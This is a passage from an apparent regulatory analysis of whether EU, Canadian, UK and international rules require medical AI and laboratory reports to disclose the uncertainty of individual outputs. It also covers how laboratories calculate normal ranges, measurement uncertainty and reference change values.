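It is unclear whether point 15.1 applies to software that gives a probability, such as a 30% risk of sepsis. The MDR does not define accuracy.

The argument for including probabilities starts from the words "diagnostic devices". The earlier directive imposed this duty only on devices with a measuring function. The MDR's drafters added diagnostic devices, which suggests that they wanted to cover products that identify disease without measuring anything in the ordinary sense. Under the MDR's classification rules, a device allows direct diagnosis if it provides "decisive information for the diagnosis". Software that estimates a patient's chance of having sepsis can fit that description.

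The argument against applying point 15 of the MDR to risk estimates is that accuracy, in measurement, means closeness to a true value. A thermometer reading can be compared with the patient's real temperature, but a patient who turns out to have sepsis does not prove that a 30% risk estimate was wrong. Point 15 also requires measurements in legal units, which suggests that its drafters were thinking of instruments. The instructions for use must state a degree of accuracy only for devices with a measuring function. The manufacturer of a calculator of future risk could also say that it is not a diagnostic device at all, because the MDR lists "prediction" and "prognosis" separately from "diagnosis".

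The broader reading is more convincing for software that helps to diagnose a current condition, because the narrower one makes the added words "diagnostic devices" nearly redundant. The broader reading is less convincing for software that predicts events years ahead. A manufacturer can test calibration across a group of patients, so the lack of a true value for one patient is not a decisive objection.

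Even the broader reading probably requires only performance-level disclosure, because point 15.1 requires the manufacturer to indicate the limits of accuracy, and a sentence in the manual does that. If a thermometer's manual gives its accuracy as ±0.1 °C, a nurse knows how far off any single reading may be, because the error is similar for every patient. But a risk model may be reliable for common types of patient and very unreliable for rare ones, so a sentence describing its typical error can mislead a doctor about an unusual patient.

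### Laboratory software

Software that interprets laboratory tests may come under a separate law, Regulation (EU) 2017/746 on in vitro diagnostic devices (IVDR). An in vitro diagnostic examines samples taken from the body, such as blood or tissue. Software that uses only these test results generally falls under the IVDR. If it also uses other data, such as vital signs, the applicable law depends on which data mainly determine the result, according to the MDCG's guidance.

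The IVDR is much more specific about error. Its Annex I, *General Safety and Performance Requirements*, distinguishes how well a test measures something (analytical performance) from how well the result identifies a condition (clinical performance). Analytical performance includes bias, precision and the smallest amount the test can detect. Clinical performance includes sensitivity, specificity, positive and negative predictive value, and the values to expect in healthy and affected people. The instructions for use must report the relevant performance characteristics and anything that may interfere with the test.

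This would settle much of the argument about "limits of accuracy" if it applied to all decision support software. The IVDR defines positive predictive value in relation to "a given population", so a manufacturer cannot sensibly report it without describing the patients. The MDR has no equivalent list. Two products that estimate the same risk could therefore face different disclosure duties because one relies on blood tests and the other on vital signs. But the IVDR's duties concern a product's overall performance, so they do not require an interval around an individual patient's risk or a warning that the patient is unlike those in the study.

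### Which devices are high-risk under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties on accuracy and transparency apply only to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if the MDR or IVDR requires a third party, such as a notified body, to assess it. An AI system that is a safety component of a larger device is high-risk if the device needs such an assessment.

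*MDCG 2025-6* (2025), which the European Commission announced on 19 June 2025, is the official but non-binding guidance on how the AI Act fits with the MDR and IVDR. The MDCG wrote it with the Artificial Intelligence Board (AIB), a body of national representatives set up by the AI Act. The consultancy OpenRegulatory explains in a piece also titled *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) that most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk under the AI Act, but that this does not change their class under the MDR or IVDR. Manufacturers can add the AI Act's requirements to their existing technical files and quality systems instead of running a separate compliance programme.

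Rule 11 therefore also affects whether an AI product is high-risk. Products in class IIa or above generally are, but class I products generally are not. Software that a hospital makes for its own use also appears not to be high-risk, because the MDR does not require a notified body to assess it.

The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs and excludes those that only follow rules written by people, such as a simple drug-dose reminder. It is less clear whether the Act covers a calculator based on an ordinary regression equation, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some basic statistical methods. Two cardiovascular calculators could give equally uncertain predictions for a patient, yet only the one using machine learning might have to meet the Act's requirements.

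### Article 13: information for the hospital

Article 13 sets out what the provider (usually the manufacturer) must tell the deployer (the organisation using the system, typically a hospital or clinic). The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. When appropriate, they must also describe performance for particular groups of people and give specifications for the input data.

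These duties are performance-level, but they go further than the MDR's. A manufacturer that knew its model performed worse on scans from an older machine would have to disclose that. If the manufacturer considered a breakdown by age appropriate, a hospital could also learn that sensitivity was 85% overall but 70% in patients over 80.

Article 13(1) provides some basis for case-level disclosure because it requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A hospital could argue that nobody can properly interpret a risk estimate without knowing how wide its uncertainty interval is. That argument has merit, but the detailed list in Article 13(3) concerns the instructions for use, which are the same for every patient. A provider could reasonably answer that a good explanation of the scale and its limitations is enough.

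### Article 14: oversight by a person

Article 14 comes closer to requiring disclosure for each case. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and decide "in any particular situation" to disregard or override it.

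A doctor deciding which of today's 20 outputs to override needs a way to tell which are less reliable. A warning about a missing blood test or an unfamiliar type of patient could help with this, while general accuracy figures cannot. Case-level disclosure is therefore a natural way to meet Article 14, and for some products it may be the only practical way.

Article 14 does not explicitly require a system to display its uncertainty. A provider could instead comply by showing which variables drove the output, offering training, or making the original scan easy to inspect. The duty to make users aware of automation bias is even looser, because a general warning that people over-rely on software can satisfy it. Such a warning does not tell a doctor whether a particular output is wrong.

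### Article 15: declared accuracy

Article 15 requires a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life, and requires the provider to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The provider chooses the metrics and does not expressly have to give confidence intervals or report calibration, even though a model with good sensitivity can still consistently overestimate risk.

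The article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities, instead of setting them itself. This work could lead to a requirement to report intervals without any change to the law.

### Article 86: explanations for patients

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. It does not cover a device that is high-risk only because a notified body must assess it. Annex III does list systems for triaging emergency patients, some of which are medical devices.

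If such a system wrongly placed a patient low in the queue, the patient could ask the hospital to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The explanation comes after the decision, and Article 86 does not expressly require it to mention uncertainty. The right to an explanation does not apply to most decision support software.

### Language models and their suppliers

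The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, could help companies that build assistants on another company's language model learn the model's limitations. It amends Article 25 of the AI Act, under which the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give.

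A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the purpose of someone else's AI system. The original provider must then help the new provider, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes. This could give the maker of a diagnostic assistant information it would otherwise struggle to obtain. But the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could put that in its terms, and a manufacturer that ignored them would have to find the chatbot's failures without the company's help.

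### Standards

Harmonised standards turn broad legal duties into technical instructions. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. EN ISO 14971, the standard for risk management under the MDR, requires manufacturers to assess the risks that remain after they have made a product as safe as they can, and to tell users about the significant ones. It sets out a general process, so the manufacturer still has to decide whether a misleadingly precise risk score is a significant remaining risk.

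The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards for the AI Act on subjects including transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Delays in this work were one reason for the digital omnibus, which also tells the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. These standards could matter more for uncertainty disclosure than the Act's articles, since a standard could specify that a declared sensitivity needs a confidence interval or describe how to test a case-level warning.

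### The position in December 2026

The digital omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. MDCG 2025-6 predates this change.

| Provision | Status in December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| MDR Annex I and Rule 11 | Apply now | Since May 2021 |
| IVDR Annex I | Applies now | Since May 2022 |
| AI Act, Article 4 on staff knowledge of AI | Applies now | Since February 2025, amended July 2026 |
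| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 for systems in Annex III | Adopted, not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 for devices covered by Article 6(1) | Adopted, not yet applicable | 2 August 2028 |
| Revision of the MDR and IVDR | Proposal | No date |

Article 4 is the only one of these AI Act provisions that already affects hospitals. It requires providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of their staff, whatever the risk class of the software. A hospital could use AI literacy training to explain what a positive predictive value means. The omnibus clarifies that hospitals do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

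Many products will remain outside Articles 13 to 15 even after August 2028. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before that date, it can keep selling the same type and model until it makes a significant change to the design. A sepsis model launched in July 2028 could stay on sale for years without the accuracy information that Article 13 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which may help publicly run hospitals if they count as such authorities. Software changes more often than most devices, so how long products stay exempt will depend largely on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

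The Commission can also narrow the duties. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt delegated acts that specify where product law already gives equivalent protection and which parts of the AI Act it will therefore limit. The limits can cover Articles 9 to 15 but must not reduce the overall level of protection. The case for overlap is strongest for Article 15's declaration of accuracy, which resembles the MDR's rule on performance characteristics. It is weaker for Article 14, because the MDR has general requirements on user errors but none that mentions automation bias.

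### The proposed revision of the MDR

A separate reform could have a larger effect. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December, aims to simplify the MDR and IVDR. It would also amend Annex I of the AI Act, the list of product laws that determines how the Act applies to each type of product.

The MDR and IVDR are currently in Section A of that list, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements are due to apply to devices directly. The proposal would move them to Section B. Most of the AI Act, including Articles 13 to 15, does not apply directly to Section B products, and lawmakers are supposed to write corresponding requirements into the product law instead. The digital omnibus has already moved machinery this way, and it requires the Commission to add the relevant AI requirements to the machinery regulation, with effect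 by 2 August 2028. If lawmakers did the same for medical devices, manufacturers might face similar duties under the MDR and IVDR. Without such an instruction to the Commission, the duties on subgroup performance and automation bias could disappear.

The proposal would also relax the classification of certain devices, as the regulatory specialist Marcelo Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* (2026). A revised Rule 11 would put more software in the lower classes. This could reduce disclosure even if the MDR stayed in Section A, because an AI product that moved from class IIa to class I would no longer need a notified body and would therefore generally stop being high-risk. The manufacturer would still have to state the product's limits of accuracy under the MDR, but no independent body would check them before sale.

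TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing companies, has campaigned against the change. In its September statement, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it warned that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act with little public attention. Some of its members are notified bodies that earn money from assessments, so they have a commercial interest in keeping the assessments. Its point about independent checks still deserves an answer, since a hospital can rarely test a manufacturer's figures before buying a product.

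The EU's legislators are still working on the text. Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. National health ministers agreed their position on 8 December, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). The same day, in *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband welcomed parts of the ministers' position but criticised it for weakening AI safety requirements. Parliament and the ministers must agree on a single text before it becomes law. Until then, a manufacturer planning a product for 2028 has to prepare for Articles 13 to 15 without knowing whether they will apply to it.

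## Other countries' rules, and all the regimes compared

Canada's regulator comes closer than the American or European ones to asking manufacturers to measure case-level uncertainty. But it does so in guidance, and wants the estimate in the licence application rather than on the clinician's screen. British rules require less, although the UK government has promised to reform them. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators agree on common principles, treats an unexplained probability of error as a risk but cannot make anyone disclose it.

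### Canada

Health Canada's *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025) lists what manufacturers should consider including when they apply for a licence. The items under testing include an "estimate of the uncertainty of the outputs", with supporting evidence and a justification of the method.

The justification may be the most valuable part. The ovarian tumour study by Barreñada and colleagues showed that an interval that reflects only sampling variability can leave out most of the uncertainty. A manufacturer that used such an interval would have to explain to the regulator why it had left out the other sources.

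"Uncertainty of the outputs" may not mean case-level uncertainty. The maker of a sepsis tool could calculate an interval for each patient's risk, or report that its estimates are typically within five percentage points. The case-level reading is more natural because the guidance covers "performance uncertainty" separately, under labelling, and gives confidence intervals as the example. But guidance is drafted less tightly than a statute, so the difference in wording may mean little.

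On either reading, the estimate goes to the regulator. For users, Health Canada suggests labelling that gives detailed test results, including subgroup results and confidence intervals, and describes known failure modes and the limitations of the data and testing. The labelling should also explain how to interpret "any information provided" with each output, such as a confidence score, though this wording leaves manufacturers free to provide none. If a product does show a score, a doctor could at least learn from the explanation whether "12%" is the patient's risk or a measure of the model's confidence.

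In the guidance, Health Canada also asks manufacturers to describe any uncertainty in the reference standard, such as experts' diagnoses, that they test their software against. Confidence intervals do not capture this uncertainty. If two experts read the same records and disagree about which patients had sepsis, the tool's measured sensitivity depends on whose diagnoses the manufacturer used. Health Canada also asks manufacturers to consider comparing how common the condition is in their data and in the intended population. A reviewer could then see that a positive predictive value of 30% will not hold in hospitals where sepsis is rarer.

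Health Canada describes this as information to consider rather than fixed requirements. A manufacturer that lacks an item should justify the gap or offer an alternative. The guidance has more force than ordinary advice because most manufacturers need a licence to sell, and the regulator can request more information at any time during its review. The minister can also attach binding conditions to a licence, such as further tests after the product goes on sale. Canada could use these conditions to check whether a risk score stays calibrated in its hospitals, but the results would go to the regulator and not necessarily to clinicians.

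### The international principles

IMDRF's members include the regulators of the US, the EU, the UK, Canada, Australia, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) contains ten principles, which build on a list that FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator drew up in 2021.

The word "uncertainty" appears in only one of the principles. Principle 6, on the choice and design of the model, lists "uncertainty and variability in the device inputs, outputs, and clinical use conditions" among its considerations. A company could follow this by setting stricter performance goals, without telling users anything. Principle 9, on what users should learn, does not mention uncertainty. It covers performance for appropriate subgroups, acceptable inputs, known limitations and, where possible, the basis for an output.

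Principle 7 could still affect disclosure. It calls for testing clinicians and software together, including whether users rely too much on the software and how well they understand its outputs. A manufacturer that added a confidence score would therefore need to test how clinicians use it.

IMDRF presents the principles as a "call to action" to regulators and standards bodies, so they do not bind manufacturers. World Health Organization guidance on AI is not binding either. Both can influence national rules, but a hospital could not enforce either against a supplier.

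A newer draft, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), addresses error more directly, listing "lack of explanation on probability of error" among the risks related to information. This makes the omission itself a hazard. Device manufacturers already have to identify and control hazards, so a regulator that adopted this wording could ask how a manufacturer had dealt with this one. The manufacturer might reply that more figures would cause information overload, which is also on the list.

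The draft's list of labelling elements is less demanding. It includes measured performance, subgroup performance, known limitations and how to interpret the output, but not how reliability varies from one output to another. The sample metrics do not include a direct test of calibration, even though IMDRF warns that calibration may worsen when the setting differs from the one used for validation. For language models, the draft suggests perplexity, which measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next word. Perplexity would be a poor guide to whether a diagnosis is right, because a model can assign high probability to the words of a wrong diagnosis.

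IMDRF gives the example of a thermometer whose model could report a temperature, a category such as "fever", or just "positive", and says manufacturers need to test these outputs differently. The outputs also differ in how much uncertainty they hide. If the threshold is 38 °C, patients at 38.1 °C and 40 °C both get "positive", and a nurse who sees only that word cannot tell which result is borderline. A sepsis alert that does not show the underlying risk has the same problem.

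The IMDRF draft also covers products built on another company's language model. Manufacturers should assess and document that model's limitations, biases and "uncertainties". Users should receive information about the model and its limitations, but the word "uncertainties" does not appear there. As in Canada, the most specific information about uncertainty might never reach the clinician.

IMDRF states that the framework is neither regulation nor guidance, and it may still change before the final version.

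### The United Kingdom

When the UK left the EU, Great Britain kept device rules based on the older directives, which require manufacturers to state limits of accuracy only for measuring devices. The maker of a risk score therefore has a better argument for omitting those limits in Great Britain than in the EU.

Much software also reaches the British market without an independent check. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes the conclusions of an expert commission set up in 2025 by the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The commission found that many manufacturers self-declare their AI products as class I, which leaves the products' risks and benefits poorly understood. In its research, 73% of respondents disagreed that current regulation is sufficient to ensure safety and performance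 standards, and 61% considered the clinical evidence requirements insufficient.

The commission published its final report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), on 10 September. Ministers accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

Several of the commission's recommendations could improve disclosure. According to HTN, the commission wants more transparency for device users, user-centred design, more regular performance reporting and a way for manufacturers to report declining performance. It also proposes changing how software is classified and fining manufacturers that break the law. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), a statement from England's patient safety investigator, welcomes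 a recommendation that MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people use a product. Such advice could cover how to display a risk so that a tired doctor reads it correctly.

Regular performance reports may contribute the most to performance-level disclosure. If a sepsis tool's sensitivity fell from 80% at launch to 65% two years later, a yearly report could reveal the decline, which the original confidence interval would not show.

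It is less clear what clinicians will see. MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) says the changes could give professionals "better information and evidence about AI tools". A model card would fit that description, but so would a leaflet with no confidence intervals. HTN's account mentions no duty to show the uncertainty of individual outputs. The government's acceptance commits it to act, but manufacturers' legal duties stay the same until new rules take effect.

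Some language-model software will fall outside these duties. HTN reports that, according to MHRA, products intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for review are not regulated as devices. MHRA advises users of these products to consider what information they need for safe deployment, so it is up to hospitals to ask about errors.

### The regimes side by side

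In this table, warnings about inputs and known limitations have their own column, separate from other case-level disclosure.

| Regime | Performance-level figures required | Case-level uncertainty required | Input or limitation warnings required | Where disclosed | Binding or advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: FDA guidance on software outside the device definition | Validation results recommended | No | Recommended, including the patient's missing inputs | Labelling or screen | Advisory |
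| US: FDA regulation on software that prioritises scans | Yes, with statistical uncertainty | No | Yes | Labelling | Binding for this product type |
| US: FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Recommended, with confidence intervals | Confidence of predictions recommended "as applicable", but only in summary | Recommended | Labelling and public summary | Draft, advisory |
| US: ONC model cards | Yes | No | Yes | Screen or link | Binding for certified record software until 27 December 2026 |
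| EU: MDR | Limits of accuracy, for diagnostic and measuring devices | No | Yes | Instructions for use | Binding |
| EU: IVDR | Yes, such as sensitivity and predictive values | No | Yes | Instructions for use | Binding |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Yes, with metrics the provider chooses | Not expressly | Yes | Instructions for use and system design | Binding on high-risk devices from August 2028, unless reform intervenes |
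| Great Britain: device regulations | Limits of accuracy, for measuring devices | No | Yes, in general terms | Instructions for use | Binding |
| Canada: Health Canada guidance | Recommended, with confidence intervals | Estimate recommended in test evidence | Recommended | Licence application and labelling | Advisory |
| International: IMDRF principles | Subgroup performance recommended | No | Recommended | Information for users | Advisory |
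| International: IMDRF draft framework | Recommended | No, but a missing explanation of error counts as a risk | Recommended | Labelling, sometimes on screen | Draft, advisory |

Every regime addresses overall performance, but few of the binding rules require manufacturers to show how precise their figures are. Among the binding rules in the table, only FDA's regulation on prioritising scans expressly requires test results to include their statistical uncertainty.

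Regulators also discuss the uncertainty of outputs more readily in non-binding texts. Health Canada requests an estimate in guidance, FDA mentions the confidence of predictions in a draft, and IMDRF mentions the probability of error in another draft. The binding rules already in force mostly concern the product as a whole. One likely reason is that a regulator can check a product's error rates once, before sale, but would need a separate way to test whether figures for individual cases are right.

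Most of the required information is in documents rather than on the screen. ONC's model cards, which clinicians can open from the health record, are a partial exception, but the requirement ends this month.

The table supports the claim that no major regime imposes a general duty to show case-level uncertainty, at least for the US, the EU, Great Britain and Canada. One of two provisions that come close is the FDA's recommendation that software outside the device definition flag missing or unexpected inputs for an individual patient, but a developer can follow it without estimating how far off a risk estimate may be.

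The other is Article 14 of the AI Act. If standards bodies or courts read it as requiring high-risk systems to show which outputs are doubtful, many devices in the EU would in effect have to disclose case-level uncertainty. Nobody has settled that question yet.

It is not established that Australia, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore lack a duty to disclose uncertainty. Their regulators belong to IMDRF, but each applies its own device law and can require more than IMDRF has agreed. Anyone claiming that no such duty exists worldwide would first have to check those countries' rules.

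## What laboratory reports disclose about normal ranges and error

Medical laboratories have been sending doctors uncertain numbers for far longer than software companies have, so they are an obvious model for a disclosure rule. A typical blood test report shows a normal range beside each result, but it rarely shows how far off the measurement may be. The two are easy to confuse. US law entitles the doctor who ordered a test to the normal range, whereas the main international standard requires laboratories to give their margin of error only to people who ask for it.

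### Where a normal range comes from

A potassium result of 4.7 mmol/L means little to a reader who doesn't know what is usual. In *What information on measurement uncertainty should be communicated to clinicians, and how?*, Plebani, Sciacovelli and colleagues argue that a laboratory result has no informative value until someone compares it with a normal range, a threshold for diagnosis or treatment, or the patient's own earlier result.

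A normal range, technically called a reference interval, covers the central 95% of results from a healthy reference group. If a laboratory tests 200 healthy people, it sets the limits so that the five lowest and five highest results fall outside. Each limit depends on a handful of people, so testing another 200 would give slightly different limits. Reports normally print the limits as if they were exact.

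Many laboratories don't recruit volunteers to set their own normal ranges. LabCE, a training company, says a US laboratory may adopt the manufacturer's range or a published one, but must first verify it on an appropriate number of samples. The range must suit the specimen type and the age and sex of the laboratory's patients.

A reference interval describes healthy people, so it does not show how many sick people have results inside it. Decision limits are thresholds for diagnosis, such as the fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL usually used to diagnose diabetes. Plebani and colleagues explain that reference intervals are meant to confirm health with high specificity, typically 95%, while decision limits are generally meant to detect a disease or risk with high sensitivity.

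### What US law entitles the doctor to see

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) regulations govern US laboratories that test patients' samples. Section 493.1291(d) of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) says that reference intervals "must be available" to the authorised person who ordered the test and, if applicable, to whoever is responsible for using the result. State law decides who is authorised, according to the definitions in the online edition of the regulations (eCFR). The rule doesn't strictly require the laboratory to print the interval beside the result, but that is the simplest way to comply.

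Each laboratory sets the normal ranges for the tests it performs, so two laboratories can lawfully give different ranges for the same substance. This makes sense if their instruments or patients differ, but it also means that the same result can be "high" at one hospital and normal at another.

The next paragraph of the regulation requires the laboratory to give clients, on request, a list of its test methods and their performance specifications, such as accuracy and precision. CDC's *Addendum S*, an older copy of the rule, also requires information that may affect interpretation, such as which substances in a sample interfere with the test. Under CLIA, therefore, everyone who orders a test gets the normal range, but only those who ask get the error data.

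The error data need not include a margin of error for a patient's result. *It's not me, it's MU!*, a workshop advertisement from the supplier Thermo Fisher, states that the CLIA regulations never mention measurement uncertainty.

### The false alarms built into normal ranges

Because a reference interval excludes 5% of healthy people by design, a healthy person who has one test has a 5% chance of a flagged result. With 20 independent tests, the chance that every result is normal is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one flag is about 64%.

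The figure for a real panel is lower than 64% because the tests are not fully independent. Haemoglobin and the red blood cell count, for example, tend to rise and fall together. But a healthy person who has 20 tests will still get one flag on average, and a doctor who investigates every flag will order many unnecessary tests.

Nearly all laboratories use the same 95% convention for normal ranges, so a doctor can learn the false-alarm rate once and apply it to hundreds of tests. The specificity of alerting software varies by product and hospital, so users have to look it up.

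A sepsis tool that recalculates its score every hour gives a patient without sepsis many chances of a false alert, just as a panel of tests gives a healthy person many chances of a result outside the normal range.

### How a laboratory calculates its margin of error

Measurement uncertainty is the range in which the true value could reasonably lie, given the error of the measuring procedure. Laboratories estimate it from repeated daily measurements of quality-control material, a stable sample made to resemble a patient's. They can't estimate it by comparing patients' results with the true values, because nobody knows those values.

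ISO's *Medical laboratories* (2019), a technical specification also known as ISO/TS 20914, recommends a "top-down" method based on these routine measurements. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization. The laboratory collects control results over a long period, so that they include new batches of reagent, recalibrations and changes of staff. It then calculates their standard deviation, a measure of scatter. It combines this with the uncertainty of the calibrator, the material it uses to set up the instrument:

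combined uncertainty = √(control scatter² + calibrator uncertainty²)

Multiplying the result by about 2 gives a range that should contain the true value with 95% confidence.

*Measurement Uncertainty Guide* (Gulati and Becker, 2026), written for laboratories seeking accreditation from the College of American Pathologists (CAP), gives an example for potassium. One instrument measured a control sample 105 times over six months, with an average of 4.69 mmol/L and a standard deviation of 0.31. The example treats the calibrator's uncertainty as zero. Multiplying 0.31 by 1.96 gives ±0.61, so a patient with a result of 4.69 could have a true value from 4.08 to 5.30.

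This calculation may understate the uncertainty because Gulati and Becker average the six monthly standard deviations, which leaves out variation between months. The control's monthly average was 5.08 in March and 4.46 in July. If the laboratory used the same control sample throughout, pooling all 105 results would give a range of about ±0.86 instead of ±0.61. Risk intervals that reflect only sampling variability also leave out other sources of uncertainty.

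Laboratory specialists also disagree about bias, meaning a test's consistent tendency to read high or low. ISO's approach assumes that the laboratory has already eliminated any medically significant bias it knows about. Plebani and colleagues would include bias whenever doctors compare the result with a decision limit. That seems right, since a precise glucose test that always reads 5% high would still lead doctors to diagnose diabetes in some people who don't have it.

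No version of the calculation covers mistakes made before the sample reaches the instrument, which Gulati and Becker call the biggest source of errors in medical tests. A tourniquet left on too long can raise measured lactate by 10% to 30%. Laboratories can't detect this error with control material because it isn't drawn from a patient's arm.

### Does the laboratory have to print it?

ISO 15189, the international quality standard for medical laboratories, is mandatory in some countries and voluntary in others. Clause 7.3.4 of the 2022 edition, which Gulati and Becker reproduce, requires laboratories to evaluate measurement uncertainty where relevant, compare it with a performance specification and review it regularly. If a laboratory leaves a test out of this evaluation, it must document why.

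Under the same clause, laboratories must make the information available to users "on request". Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, confirms that ISO 15189 does not require measurement uncertainty in reports, and contrasts it with ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories. ISO/TS 20914 recommends against routinely reporting uncertainty estimates with patients' results. ISO confirmed that specification in October 2023, according to the standards database Genorma.

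ISO 15189 supports a duty to calculate the uncertainty, check it against a limit and provide it to anyone who asks, but it is not a precedent for showing an uncertainty interval on every screen.

Two details of the clause would be useful in a software rule. When a laboratory answers a question about measurement uncertainty, it must take into account other sources of uncertainty, such as natural variation in the patient, so a literal answer of "±0.61" is not enough. For tests that turn a number into "positive" or "negative" at a threshold, the laboratory must estimate the uncertainty of the underlying number, using representative positive and negative samples. A sepsis alert is the same kind of output, because the software reduces a risk score to yes or no.

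National rules can be weaker than ISO 15189. Aljohani (2026), in *Are accreditation standards fit for measurement uncertainty in clinical laboratories?*, compared seven of Saudi Arabia's mandatory laboratory standards with ISO 15189 and found that none of the seven had an explicit requirement on measurement uncertainty. The Saudi standards did cover quality control and calibration well, so laboratories there already collect much of the data they would need to estimate measurement uncertainty.

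Laboratories can disclose uncertainty on request. HSL, a group of British laboratories, offers the measurement uncertainty for any of its tests to users who ask. Gloucestershire Hospitals (2019) explains measurement uncertainty in a public document, using the example of a creatinine result of 64 µmol/L, for which the true value could be anywhere from 61 to 67.

### When a change is more than noise

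Doctors often want to know whether a patient is getting better or worse, and the margin of error around a single result is a poor guide to that. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, varies from day to day in people whose kidneys are stable. The reference change value accounts for both this natural variation and the laboratory's imprecision:

reference change value = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

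CVa is the laboratory's analytical variation and CVi is the variation within one person, both as percentages. The formula includes √2 because the earlier and later results both vary. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%.

With 3% analytical variation and 4.5% within-person variation, the combined variation is 5.4% and the reference change value is about 15%. A 10% rise in a patient's creatinine, from 80 to 88 µmol/L, may therefore be noise, while a 25% rise, from 80 to 100 µmol/L, probably reflects a real change.

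A real decline in kidney function can begin with a small rise, so a change below 15% does not prove that the patient is stable. About one stable patient in 20 will show a change of more than 15% by chance.

Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from variation within the patient. If the laboratory had no measurement error, the threshold would fall only from 15% to 12.5%. A doctor who knew only the measurement uncertainty would therefore treat many trivial changes as meaningful. Gulati and Becker describe a glucose result of 262 mg/dL with a range of ±4, and correctly say that a result of 265 a month later would not justify changing treatment. But a result of 270 would not be convincing either, even though it is outside the range. Given the 4.7% within-person variation that Aljohani reports for glucose, the result would have to change by about 13%, or 35 mg/dL, to be convincing.

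The threshold also differs greatly between tests. The table uses Aljohani's figures for within-person variation and for the imprecision a good laboratory should achieve. The last column gives the threshold calculated from them with the formula.

| Test | Within-person variation | Target for laboratory imprecision | Reference change value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2% |
| HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood glucose | 1.7% | 0.9% | 5% |
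| Creatinine | 4.4% | 2.2% | 14% |
| Cholesterol | 5.3% | 2.7% | 16% |
| Thyroid-stimulating hormone | 17.8% | 8.9% | 55% |

A 10% change would be remarkable for sodium but meaningless for thyroid-stimulating hormone. Few doctors could remember how large a change matters for every test they order, so the laboratory has good reason to tell them.

### How many laboratories print it, and what clinicians know

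Very few laboratories print measurement uncertainty on their reports. *MU Survey 2015* (Westgard, 2015) collected answers from more than 550 laboratory professionals in over 85 countries. Outside the US, fewer than 10% of laboratories included measurement uncertainty in their results, and 85% did not routinely offer it to clinicians.

A larger survey, *MU Survey 2024* (Westgard, 2024), found little change. It covered more than 1,300 laboratories in over 110 countries. Among those that perform between 100,000 and a million tests a year, just over 60% calculated measurement uncertainty, but fewer than 7% routinely reported it, and the most common practice was to do nothing with the figure.

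Clinicians seldom ask laboratories for measurement uncertainty. According to Westgard, 41.5% of all laboratories in the 2024 survey had never received a request for it, down from over half in 2015. Fewer than 5% received regular requests in either survey.

Westgard QC, which sells quality-control products and training, recruited participants through its own website, newsletter and social media, so these are not random samples. One respondent complained that the questions were leading, and Westgard replied that the company "always has a strong perspective". The exact percentages may therefore be unreliable. But respondents can easily check whether their reports include an uncertainty figure, and only an enormous bias could hide a widespread practice of printing one.

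One explanation for the lack of requests is that clinicians have never learned what to ask for. Ozturk Emre, Karpuzoglu and colleagues interviewed 399 clinicians in six regions of Turkey for *Utilization of biological variation data in the interpretation of laboratory test results* (2020). About 60% knew that results vary because of the laboratory or how the sample is handled, but only 3.5% knew about natural variation within and between people. None used the reference change value. Most worked at university or training hospitals, where clinicians might know more about the subject than average.

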